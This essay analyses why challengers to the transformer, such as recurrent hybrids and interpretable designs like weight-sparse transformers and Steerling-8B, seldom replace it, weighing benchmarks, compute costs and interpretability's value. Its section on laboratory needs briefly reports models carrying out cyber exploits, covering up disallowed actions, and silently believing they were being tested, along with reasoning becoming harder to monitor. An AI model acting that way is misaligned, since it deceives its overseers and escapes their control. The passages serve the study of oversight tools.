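Studies of architectural changes in general give a rough idea of how often such changes succeed. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Fedus, Narang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of published changes to the transformer in a single codebase and compared each with a 223-million-parameter baseline, using the same data and almost always the same training settings. Most brought no meaningful improvement.

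Most of the changes that did help were minor, such as a different activation function (the simple nonlinear step inside a layer), made the model larger or slower, or had been invented in the codebase that the team used for its tests. The success of this last group suggests that a design's performance can depend on details of the code around it, which would favor whatever design the code was written for.

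Faulty reimplementations could have produced the same result, so Fedus and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 methods to check the code. Six replied, and all six confirmed that it was correct. The team also tried 25 more configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, to improve its results. Only two did better than the first attempt. The better one lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the ordinary transformer's 2.182.

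Transparent attention, a failed modification that adds connections between distant layers, shows how misleading a single test can be. It scored 26.80 BLEU in translation against the baseline's 26.62, and its final pretraining loss was only 0.036 nats higher. But on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, it scored 54.3 against the baseline's 71.7.

An architecture's advantage in small models can also disappear in large ones. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained over 100 models with ten architectures, from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The ordinary transformer wasn't always the best at a given size, but it improved fastest as models grew. The Evolved Transformer, designed by automated search, had slightly lower loss than the ordinary transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but higher loss at the largest (1.55 against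 1.49).

Their results for Performer, an early form of linear attention, were much worse:

| Model | Parameters | Loss | SuperGLUE | Reading comprehension (SQuAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base | 223 million | 1.75 | 74.0 | 86.3 |
| Transformer, large | 738 million | 1.61 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
| Performer, base | 224 million | 2.23 | 53.4 | 37.8 |
| Performer, large | 739 million | 2.16 | 52.4 | 30.8 |

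When Tay and colleagues more than tripled Performer's size, its loss fell a little but its test scores got worse. In 2022 this was a good reason to doubt linear attention. It is weaker evidence about today's hybrids, which mix recurrent layers with full attention, because Performer used linear attention throughout and had neither gates nor the delta rule. The study tested no such hybrids and no state-space models.

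### A newer test, and a disagreement with Kimi K3

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese company Tencent, repeated the exercise with newer changes and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They tested 19 changes (the paper's count of 20 includes the unmodified baseline) in models of 1.2 billion parameters, each trained on 23 billion tokens. They also trained the baseline three times with different random starting points and found that its average score on 12 benchmarks varied by about 0.2 points, so a gain of half a point could be luck.

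Testing many ideas at once makes a false success more likely. With 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one is 62%. After correcting for this, Zhao and colleagues found that two changes helped, five did harm and 12 made no clear difference. One of the two helpful changes then failed to train at 3 billion parameters from all three random starts.

That training run collapsed between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000, so a laboratory would have lost only about 8% of the run. Other weaknesses don't show up in training. Replacing softmax with a simpler function, the sigmoid, raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average benchmark score by 16 points.

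These odds are less discouraging for a design meant to save money in serving, because it only has to match the transformer, and 14 of the 19 changes weren't clearly worse than the baseline. But most of the changes were small adjustments, and the study left out linear attention and state-space models. Replacing three quarters of the attention layers is a bigger change and probably a riskier one.

Small trials can also reject good designs. One of the five harmful changes was Attention Residuals, which Moonshot uses in Kimi K3 and credits with making training 1.25 times as efficient. In Tencent's tests, it lowered the average score by 6.1 points at 1.2 billion parameters and by 6.7 at 3 billion. Zhao and colleagues built their own version, kept the training settings fixed, and accept that the method may help in much larger models. A laboratory that relied on this trial would have dropped a component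 that Moonshot and Yandex both kept.

### Incumbency, inferiority and uncertainty

In the invented example, incumbency appears mainly as the cost of migration, and inferiority lowers the chance of success. But uncertainty can hold back a design that is not inferior. Even with equally good software, a laboratory might give an unproven design a 60% chance of working at full size because nobody has tried it at that size, while the transformer has been tested there many times.

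This part of the transformer's advantage shrinks once someone else takes the risk. By the time Yandex built its model, other companies had shown that large hybrids work, so Yandex only had to choose a recurrent layer.

Pure Mamba seems to have failed mostly because its unreliable recall made it worse than the transformer. RWKV hasn't had a large enough training run to judge it. Griffin did well on short tests and Google had the engineers to support it, but the saving over a transformer with shared keys and values may have been too small.

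IBM's experience is the best evidence that incumbency helped the transformer, because some of its customers' software didn't support hybrids well, though a quality problem may also have contributed. Software was an obstacle at MiniMax too, but Sun was more confident of fixing that than of fixing the weakness in reasoning.

Ai2's experience shows that the transformer's incumbency can cause delay. Immature software held back Ai2's first hybrid, but Ai2 used the design again. Incumbency seems to explain slow adoption, and perhaps IBM's reversal, better than it explains why every leading public model still uses some attention.

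### "Crushingly better"

Llion Jones, who co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need" and co-founded Sakana AI, said in Machine Learning Street Talk's *He Co-Invented the Transformer. Now* (2025) that a replacement for the transformer would have to be "obviously crushingly better". He said researchers had already found architectures that work better than transformers, but not by enough to make the industry switch.

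Jones gave two reasons. The first is that people know how to train and adjust transformers and have all the software for it. The second is that transformers keep improving, so a small laboratory can show better accuracy with a new design and then see OpenAI beat it by making a transformer ten times bigger. RWKV, with its small training budget, is in roughly the same position as that laboratory.

The transformer itself met this standard, by Jones's account. Before it arrived, papers on predicting text character by character reported improvements from 1.26 to 1.25 to 1.24 bits per character. Jones's team then tried very deep transformers and got about 1.1. Colleagues suggested that the calculation must be wrong.

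That is a drop of about 11%. In Moonshot's experiments, switching from full attention to the best hybrid lowered the loss by about 1.2%. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different tests and Jones's includes the effect of much deeper networks. Moonshot's gain was too small for anyone to have mistaken it for a calculation error, but the company still built its largest model on the design.

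Jones's standard therefore seems too strict for a partial replacement. A hybrid keeps some of the attention layers that engineers know and trust, which lowers the risk of a serious failure. Nothing in the table contradicts Jones on complete replacements. The transformer's own advantage was also smaller in some respects than it looked, as the retuned LSTM in the table shows.

Jones also said that researchers under pressure to publish or to improve a product tend to choose a safe adjustment to the transformer over a strange idea that might not work. He had an interest in this argument, because he was partly using Machine Learning Street Talk to present Sakana's own alternative. But if he is right, the transformer's incumbency has kept some good alternatives out of comparisons of finished models, because nobody developed them far enough to be included.

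### What closed laboratories may know

Everything in the table comes from organizations that publish their architectures. Because the companies behind the strongest closed models don't publish theirs, one of the leading models could already be purely recurrent or a hybrid without outsiders knowing. In the March 2026 post on Interconnects, Lambert put the chance that one of the three frontier models is recurrent at "around a coin flip", and called this a total guess. Lambert presumably counted hybrids as recurrent, since the post was about them.

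A 50% chance for at least one of the three models implies about a 21% chance for each, if the three companies chose independently. They probably didn't, because they read the same papers and face similar costs. Lambert took the idea seriously because the scaling advantage of hybrids, if it holds for very large models, would be economically hard to ignore. But Lambert also thought closed laboratories might have something as efficient as recurrent layers and better in other ways.

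Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as betting that there is another architecture still to be found with as large a gain as the transformer's over the LSTM. This suggests that OpenAI hadn't found one when he said it, but it isn't evidence about hybrids, whose measured gains are much smaller.

The lack of reports on failed trials is an even larger gap in the evidence. MiniMax explained its reversal publicly, though without the most important figures. A laboratory that tests a hybrid at moderate scale and drops it has little reason to tell anyone. The public record therefore doesn't show whether Moonshot's success was one of two such trials, which would be encouraging, or one of 20, which should make a laboratory considering a switch much more cautious.

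### The wager on the transformer

Jonathan Frankle, now chief AI scientist at the software company Databricks, bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech that a "Transformer-like" model would still hold the best results on most benchmarks in language processing when the bet came due on January 1, 2027.

Rush took that side of the wager because of S4, the state-space model that led to Mamba, but in a 2022 episode of the CS224U podcast, Rush already expected to lose. Rush argued that very large training runs take years to plan, so laboratories avoid major changes even if a better design exists. Chip makers then build hardware around the transformer, which makes it more dominant and makes alternatives harder to try. Rush called the wager as much a bet on the sociology of science as on language processing.

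Frankle was confident of winning, but according to a summary of an interview on redpointai, he considered it unclear whether transformers are fundamentally superior or simply received the effort that could have gone into scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that transformers are better than the old LSTM, at least in small models, but can't show what a decade of work on recurrent networks would have produced.

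Forecasters mostly expect Frankle to win the wager. In November 2025, 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) put the chance of a yes at 98%, up from 90% in an earlier Metaculus forecast. In April 2026, traders on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market on the wager itself, gave Frankle only a 64% chance.

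Part of that difference may come from the wording. Traders on Manifold complained that the terms don't define "Transformer-like", and asked about hybrids and mixture-of-experts models. One reported that Rush would count a mixture of experts as long as the experts are transformers. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* resolves against the transformer only if the top architecture is as different from it as it was from recurrent networks. Traders gave the transformer a 97% chance of remaining state of the art under that rule.

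Whether Kimi K3 counts as a transformer depends on the definition. Only 24 of its 93 layers use softmax attention, so a rule that required softmax in most layers would exclude it. But Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts any model that does most of its mixing between tokens with attention, including linear attention, and K3 easily qualifies. Even a pure Mamba-2 model might qualify, because its layers compute a form of linear attention with decay. Under that rule, Frankle could win the bet even if the model had no softmax attention.

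If a closed model holds the best results on January 1, Frankle and Rush may also have to settle the bet without knowing what kind of layers the model uses.

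## What the record implies for an interpretable challenger

The designs compared so far offered better quality or more efficient computation. An interpretable challenger would instead offer internal computation that people can follow. Whether this could persuade a laboratory to switch depends on how much quality the design loses, how much extra compute it needs, and who would pay for interpretability.

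Researchers usually try to understand a language model post hoc, after training it. This is hard because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The suspected cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. Post-hoc tools try to separate the concepts, but their explanations are approximate and may not match what the model does. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this mismatch the fidelity gap and describes models designed so that the explanation is inseparable from the computation.

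Adebayo (2024), in *Interpretable Intelligence*, argues that reverse engineering has produced plausible explanations but no systems that people can reliably steer. Adebayo co-founded Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, and so has a commercial interest in the argument. Supporters hope that if an interpretable model performed as well as an opaque one, laboratories would have little reason to keep building the latter.

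### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) kept the transformer's layout but forced most of its weights to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the model is less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

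Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tests, each with two possible next tokens. For each test, they searched for the smallest circuit that could pass it with the rest of the model frozen at its average values. These circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary transformer with similar loss.

One circuit, with nine connections, determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. One channel detects that a quotation mark has appeared, and another records which kind it was. An attention head uses the first as its key and the second as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type.

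Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. The sparse model failed on long lists, and so did ordinary transformers of similar ability. Studying the sparse model therefore helped predict the behavior of ordinary ones.

However, the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary transformers of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that a GPU's fastest units are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, so they run inefficiently on scattered nonzero weights. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the general-purpose units that can handle scattered weights do about 60 trillion.

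Chip makers designed the hardware for dense models, which may explain part of the penalty for sparse weights. But Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip built for sparse weights would need extra wiring to deliver each weight separately, so it couldn't do as much arithmetic in the same space. Better training methods and software could reduce the penalty, but they still think these models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. They also found it hard to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

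Later work has mostly used such models as research tools. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in an ordinary transformer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents its design as a controlled testbed.

Some kinds of sparsity do save money. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues at Sakana AI and Nvidia (2026) reached over 99% sparsity in the feedforward layers, which process each token separately, with a negligible effect on test scores. New GPU code let the sparse models run faster and use less energy, and these gains grew with model size. The team was aiming for efficiency, so the result doesn't show that the models are easier to understand.

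### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs has built a much larger model. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced it in February as the first inherently interpretable language model, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, described it in detail in August. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens within a block of 64 before it moves to the next block. Its interpretable part sits between the last transformer layer and the output, where it splits the network's final result $h$ into three parts:

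$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon,\qquad \ell_y=\hat k^\top W_y+\hat u^\top W_y+\varepsilon^\top W_y$$

Here $\hat k$ combines concepts from a library of 33,732 that Guide Labs labelled before training, and $\hat u$ combines concepts from about 101,000 that the model learned on its own. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is what the concepts don't capture. $W_y$ contains the output weights for token $y$, and $\ell_y$ is the token's score before softmax. Because these terms are added, a user can calculate exactly how much each concept raised or lowered the score.

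By Madsen and colleagues' measure, the concepts account for 87.6% of the scores in the finished base model. This share includes the discovered concepts, which nobody labelled in advance. The exact calculation also covers only the last step, from concepts to word scores. The concept module holds about 4% of the parameters, and the layers below it are an ordinary opaque transformer. A user can see that a concept such as "medical dosage" favored a word, but not how those layers activated the concept.

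A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raises another objection, that training a model to match concept labels could make it appear interpretable even if the named concepts don't drive its decisions. The additive design partly answers this because every active concept changes the scores, but it doesn't guarantee that the concepts are accurately labeled.

Madsen and colleagues also tested whether the concepts could be used to control the text. They steered the model towards 72 randomly chosen concepts, and an AI judge rated the results from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. After the main training run, steering had a combined score of 1.02, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.16. Steering had no effect at any strength on about a third of the less common concepts. Further training, which included practice in steering, raised the steering score to 1.15.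 That is no better than the earlier score for prompting, which works on any language model.

### What Steerling's scores show

The table compares Steerling-8B with the open models in Madsen and colleagues' report that have results both before and after instruction training. GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Base model, seven tests | Base model, without GSM8K | After instruction training, six tests |
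|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 60.4 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues describe the base model as within about 10% of its peers' average, which is correct for the first column. But Steerling's lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, where its score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 after extra training that included a lot of mathematics. They also state that every peer had 2 to 16 times as much training compute, but the $6ND$ estimate for Llama 2 is only about 1.3 times as much.

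None of this shows how much performance the model loses by being interpretable, because Guide Labs didn't train an 8-billion-parameter model without the concept module on the same data. LLaDA, also a diffusion model, performs much better, but it was trained with more compute and on different data.

In smaller experiments, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module at a range of sizes, and concluded that it imposes a small, fixed offset instead of a growing penalty. Their fits don't establish this. In the ordinary left-to-right models, loss falls as $C^{-0.060}$ without the module and $C^{-0.070}$ with it, so the gap narrows and the interpretable model would eventually reach a lower loss. Madsen and colleagues suggest that the curve is steeper because the concept library makes up about 89% of the smallest model, which therefore performs badly for its size, and this share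 shrinks as the rest of the network grows. The penalty at 8 billion parameters could be small, but these fits can't determine it.

Training without the remainder $\varepsilon$ more clearly hurts performance. Madsen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way, so that everything had to pass through the concepts. Its score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test on which guessing gives 25%, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with the remainder, and they kept the remainder. Guide Labs had reported in February that removing it from the finished model made little difference on several tests. Both results can be true, because the finished model was trained with the remainder.

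### Smaller designs and their penalties

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) makes the strongest later claim of equal quality. Before each feedforward layer, its models pass information through a layer that keeps only a few features active, so the readable parts are spread through the network rather than placed at the end. The models matched or beat ordinary transformers at predicting text and on two short tests. But the researchers chose ordinary models whose loss was within 1% of the interpretable models' loss, so the result shows that the design can reach that quality, but not how much more compute it needs.

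In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) directly measured the penalty for a design that keeps attention and feedforward outputs separate and limits how attention heads exchange information. With 29 million parameters, fully separate heads raised the loss by 8%, and a compromise that allows limited exchange raised it by 2.5%.

These percentages look small, but the scaling curve that Madsen and colleagues fitted for ordinary transformers gives a rough idea of what they cost. Making up a loss that is 2.5% higher takes

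$$1.025^{1/0.060}\approx1.5$$

times the compute, and making up 8% takes about 3.6 times. The curve comes from different models and data, so these are only rough figures. They are still much larger than the 16% gain in training efficiency that Moonshot measured for Kimi Linear.

### How much interpretability would have to be worth

In the earlier invented example, training costs 100, migration costs 20, and a failure costs another 100. A design that exactly matches the transformer and saves nothing in serving loses the 20 even if it is certain to work. For the switch to pay, the value $V$ of interpretability has to satisfy

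$$pV>20+100(1-p)+X$$

where $p$ is the chance of success and $X$ is the cost of any extra training compute.

| Design | Extra training cost | Value needed at a 90% chance of success | Value needed at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact parity | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| 2.5% higher loss, made up with compute | 50 | 89 | 183 |
| 8% higher loss, made up with compute | 260 | 322 | 533 |
| 100 times the compute | 9,900 | About 11,000 | About 17,000 |

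If the transformer costs $100 million to train, interpretability has to be worth $33 million in the most favorable case. At a 60% chance of success, it has to be worth as much as the training run. The last three rows leave out any extra cost of running the model, so they understate the value needed for weight-sparse transformers in particular. A design that also had Kimi Linear's compute multiplier of 1.16 would need only about $18 million at a 90% chance of success.

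### Who might supply that value

The developer is the most likely source. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes a procedure in which a developer finds the concepts behind a harmful output and suppresses them while the model runs. If this worked reliably, it could replace some expensive retraining.

Laboratories need interpretability tools. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that models including Anthropic's Claude have carried out cyber exploits against real systems and tried to cover up actions that weren't allowed. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking". Its written reasoning is becoming a less complete guide, because the newest Claude model can solve more problems without it. OpenAI has similarly reported that written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

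But Anthropic is meeting this need with post-hoc methods. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

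An interpretable architecture is therefore valuable only for what it adds to post-hoc methods of interpreting transformers. Recurrent designs faced the same problem when attention became more efficient and their own efficiency advantage shrank. Every improvement in post-hoc methods reduces the advantage of an interpretable architecture, and it benefits every laboratory that already has a transformer.

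Post-hoc interpretability methods may still leave a need unmet. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has shifted from aiming mainly at a full understanding of a model's mechanisms to research that could, within about 18 months, help with safety. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues described a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A design that made full understanding practical would offer something these teams no longer treat as their main goal. These changes also suggest that laboratories currently need quick answers to particular questions more than a complete account of a model.

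Customers, too, might pay for an interpretable model. A bank that has to justify refusing a loan might want to see which concepts influenced the answer. For now it would have to accept a much weaker model, since the instruction-trained Steerling averaged 33.6 and Llama 3 averaged 55.4. IBM's experience with hybrids suggests that customers also care whether a model runs on the software they already have.

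Regulators could do the most to change a laboratory's decision about whether to migrate. If they required interpretability, the laboratory would weigh migration against losing access to a market, and its competitors in that market would have to follow the same rule. But regulators would find it hard to require a property that so far exists only in much weaker models, and they might accept post-hoc evidence instead.

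### Do existing methods work on recurrent and hybrid models?

Post-hoc interpretability methods can compete with interpretable designs only if they keep working as standard models change. Researchers developed most of these methods for transformers, but many large open models now consist mainly of recurrent layers.

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) reproduced results from three transformer interpretability methods in Mamba and RWKV. The first averages the difference in internal activity between examples with and without a behavior, then adds that average to the model's activity to steer it. The second, the tuned lens, translates a middle layer's activity into a guess at the next token. The third uses a simple classifier to recover the correct answer from a model that has learned to give a wrong one.

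All three methods use the activity passed from layer to layer, which recurrent models also have. Methods that trace how attention moves information between tokens are harder to transfer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists open questions about how a recurrent state stores information, whether it uses superposition, and how to follow causes across many updates.

The mathematics of Gated DeltaNet shows where the difficulty lies. With $M_t=\alpha_t(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top)$, unrolling the layer's update gives

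$$o_t=\sum_{i\le t}\beta_i\,\big(k_i^\top M_{i+1}M_{i+2}\cdots M_t\,q_t\big)\,v_i$$

The bracket acts as an attention weight, so a researcher can in principle calculate how much each earlier token contributed. Unlike the raw score in full attention, which depends only on the two tokens' query and key, this weight also depends on every token in between, because each one may have weakened or overwritten the entry. Changing one token therefore changes the weights of all the tokens before it.

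Researchers began interpreting Mamba soon after it appeared. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) examined a task that others had already studied in the transformer GPT-2. For example, the model has to continue "After Ann and Bob met, Bob gave a book to" with "Ann". The paper also cites a study from the same year on locating and editing facts in Mamba.

Researchers are already applying newer interpretability methods to hybrids. The Jacobian lens translates a middle layer's activity into the concepts it represents, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a more reliable version with a public demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, a hybrid. The lens uses one linear map per layer and doesn't depend on the details of how the layer works inside. Hybrids evidently haven't made post-hoc methods useless, though the demonstration doesn't show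 that the lens works as well on a hybrid as on a transformer.

Mixture-of-experts layers, like recurrent layers, complicate analysis. Changing the activity in one layer can alter which experts later layers use, so it is hard to separate the direct effect of the change from the effect of using different experts. An interpretable challenger would become more competitive if architectural changes like these made standard models harder to analyse and the tools didn't improve enough to keep pace.

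### How far the analogy with recurrent models goes

Recurrent designs promised to save memory and time, and a laboratory can estimate those savings from its own bills. Nobody has a comparable estimate of what interpretability is worth, so we can't tell from the record of recurrent models how much a laboratory would give up for it.

The main weakness of pure recurrent models, unreliable recall, was also specific to them. Weight-sparse transformers and Steerling-8B keep attention, so they don't have this weakness. Mamba's failure to replace the transformer is therefore weak evidence about whether an interpretable design could replace it.

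The analogy is stronger for problems that affect any newcomer, and Guide Labs ran into several. In tests with 1.5 billion parameters, a training schedule that masked more and more of the text had looked slightly better than the alternative. In the full run it masked too much, and the MMLU score fell about a quarter from its peak. The labelled and discovered concepts also began to overlap late in the run, which hadn't happened in the small tests. The weakness of MiniMax's lightning hybrid had also appeared only at larger scale.

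The forecast from smaller models was also too optimistic, putting Steerling's loss at 2.61 nats when the actual figure was 2.72. Even on the steeper of the two curves Madsen and colleagues fitted, a 0.11-nat difference corresponds to about 1.8 times the compute. The cause may have been the training schedule or the data rather than the concept module, but a laboratory deciding whether to switch would face the same uncertainty.

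Post-training was also difficult. Guide Labs adapted its recipe from LLaDA, and the trained model then tended to fill whole blocks with the end-of-text marker until the team suppressed it. Steerling was 10% below the average of the five other models in the table before instruction training and 26% below it afterwards. The tests also changed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But Olmo Hybrid also lost ground when Ai2 used a recipe developed for a transformer.

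Weight-sparse models would have a software problem even on ideal hardware. Gao and colleagues found faster ways to do some sparse operations, but couldn't use them in their training method without further research.

### Explaining a trained transformer

Converting a trained transformer made recurrent layers much easier to adopt, but conversion would probably work less well for a weight-sparse model. Making the weights sparse changes all the matrices, including those that store most of the transformer's knowledge, which the recurrent conversions kept.

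Gao and colleagues took a different approach that keeps the ordinary model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" at each layer that translate the internal activity of one model into that of the other. In a four-layer model, they changed the sparse channel that records the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model. This steeply increased the ordinary model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on Python punctuation, had a weaker effect.

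Training a sparse copy of an existing model avoids migration, because users keep the original. But the copy may reach the same outputs in a different way, and then its circuits would not explain the original. Covering everything a frontier model does would also cost far too much. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest training the sparse model only on an important type of behavior, such as deception, and using the result in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe.

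### A trial model beside the flagship

Moonshot tested its recurrent layers in Kimi Linear before using them in Kimi K3. A laboratory could similarly build a small interpretable model while continuing to train transformers. If the small model failed, the laboratory would lose only the resources it spent on the trial.

Gao and colleagues propose training a series of sparse models, up to one as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. GPT-3 took about $3\times10^{23}$ operations to train. If a sparse equivalent needed 100 times as many, it would take more than four times the training compute of Qwen3-32B, and if it needed 1,000 times as many, more than 40 times. Better data and methods would lower these figures, but the trial would still be expensive without a large improvement in efficiency.

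A trial also needs a measure of success. Moonshot could compare loss, long-text scores and speed, which apply to any language model. Gao and colleagues measure interpretability by the size of circuits on simple Python tasks, while Madsen and colleagues measure it by how much of the output passes through concepts. These two measures can't be compared with each other, and neither shows whether a person could use the model to catch dangerous behavior. Gao and colleagues accept that circuit size doesn't fully capture what people mean by understanding.

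An interpretable model could be worth building even if it never replaced the transformer, because a laboratory might learn from it about ordinary models. As a small example, researchers found that a sparse model made a mistake on long lists, then found the same mistake in ordinary models.

### Is partial interpretability worth having?

Recurrent layers succeeded in hybrids, where laboratories could keep some attention and still get most of the efficiency gain. The obvious equivalent is a standard model with interpretable layers inside it, and Steerling-8B is already close to this. Its interpretable module adds few parameters, and Madsen and colleagues expect the module's share of parameters to fall below 1% in frontier models.

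Memory savings add up layer by layer, so if three quarters of a model's layers need almost no cache, the model saves about three quarters of the cache memory. But a model that is three quarters interpretable may provide less than three quarters of the benefit, because the part that matters may be in the remaining quarter.

An invented example with Steerling's additive scores shows how this can happen:

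| Possible next word | Score from concepts | Score from the remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "safe" | 4.0 | −0.1 | 3.9 |
| "unsafe" | 3.8 | 0.3 | 4.1 |

The concepts account for more than 90% of each score, and on their own they would produce the answer "safe". The remainder, which nobody can interpret, changes the answer to "unsafe".

This may be acceptable for debugging. If the concepts explain most mistakes, the developer has less work to do and can investigate the rest in other ways. A regulator who wants to know that a model has no hidden way to deceive its users needs much more, since one unreadable path could be enough. Removing the remainder would close one such path but reduce accuracy, as it did in Guide Labs' small test, and the opaque layers that select the concepts would remain.
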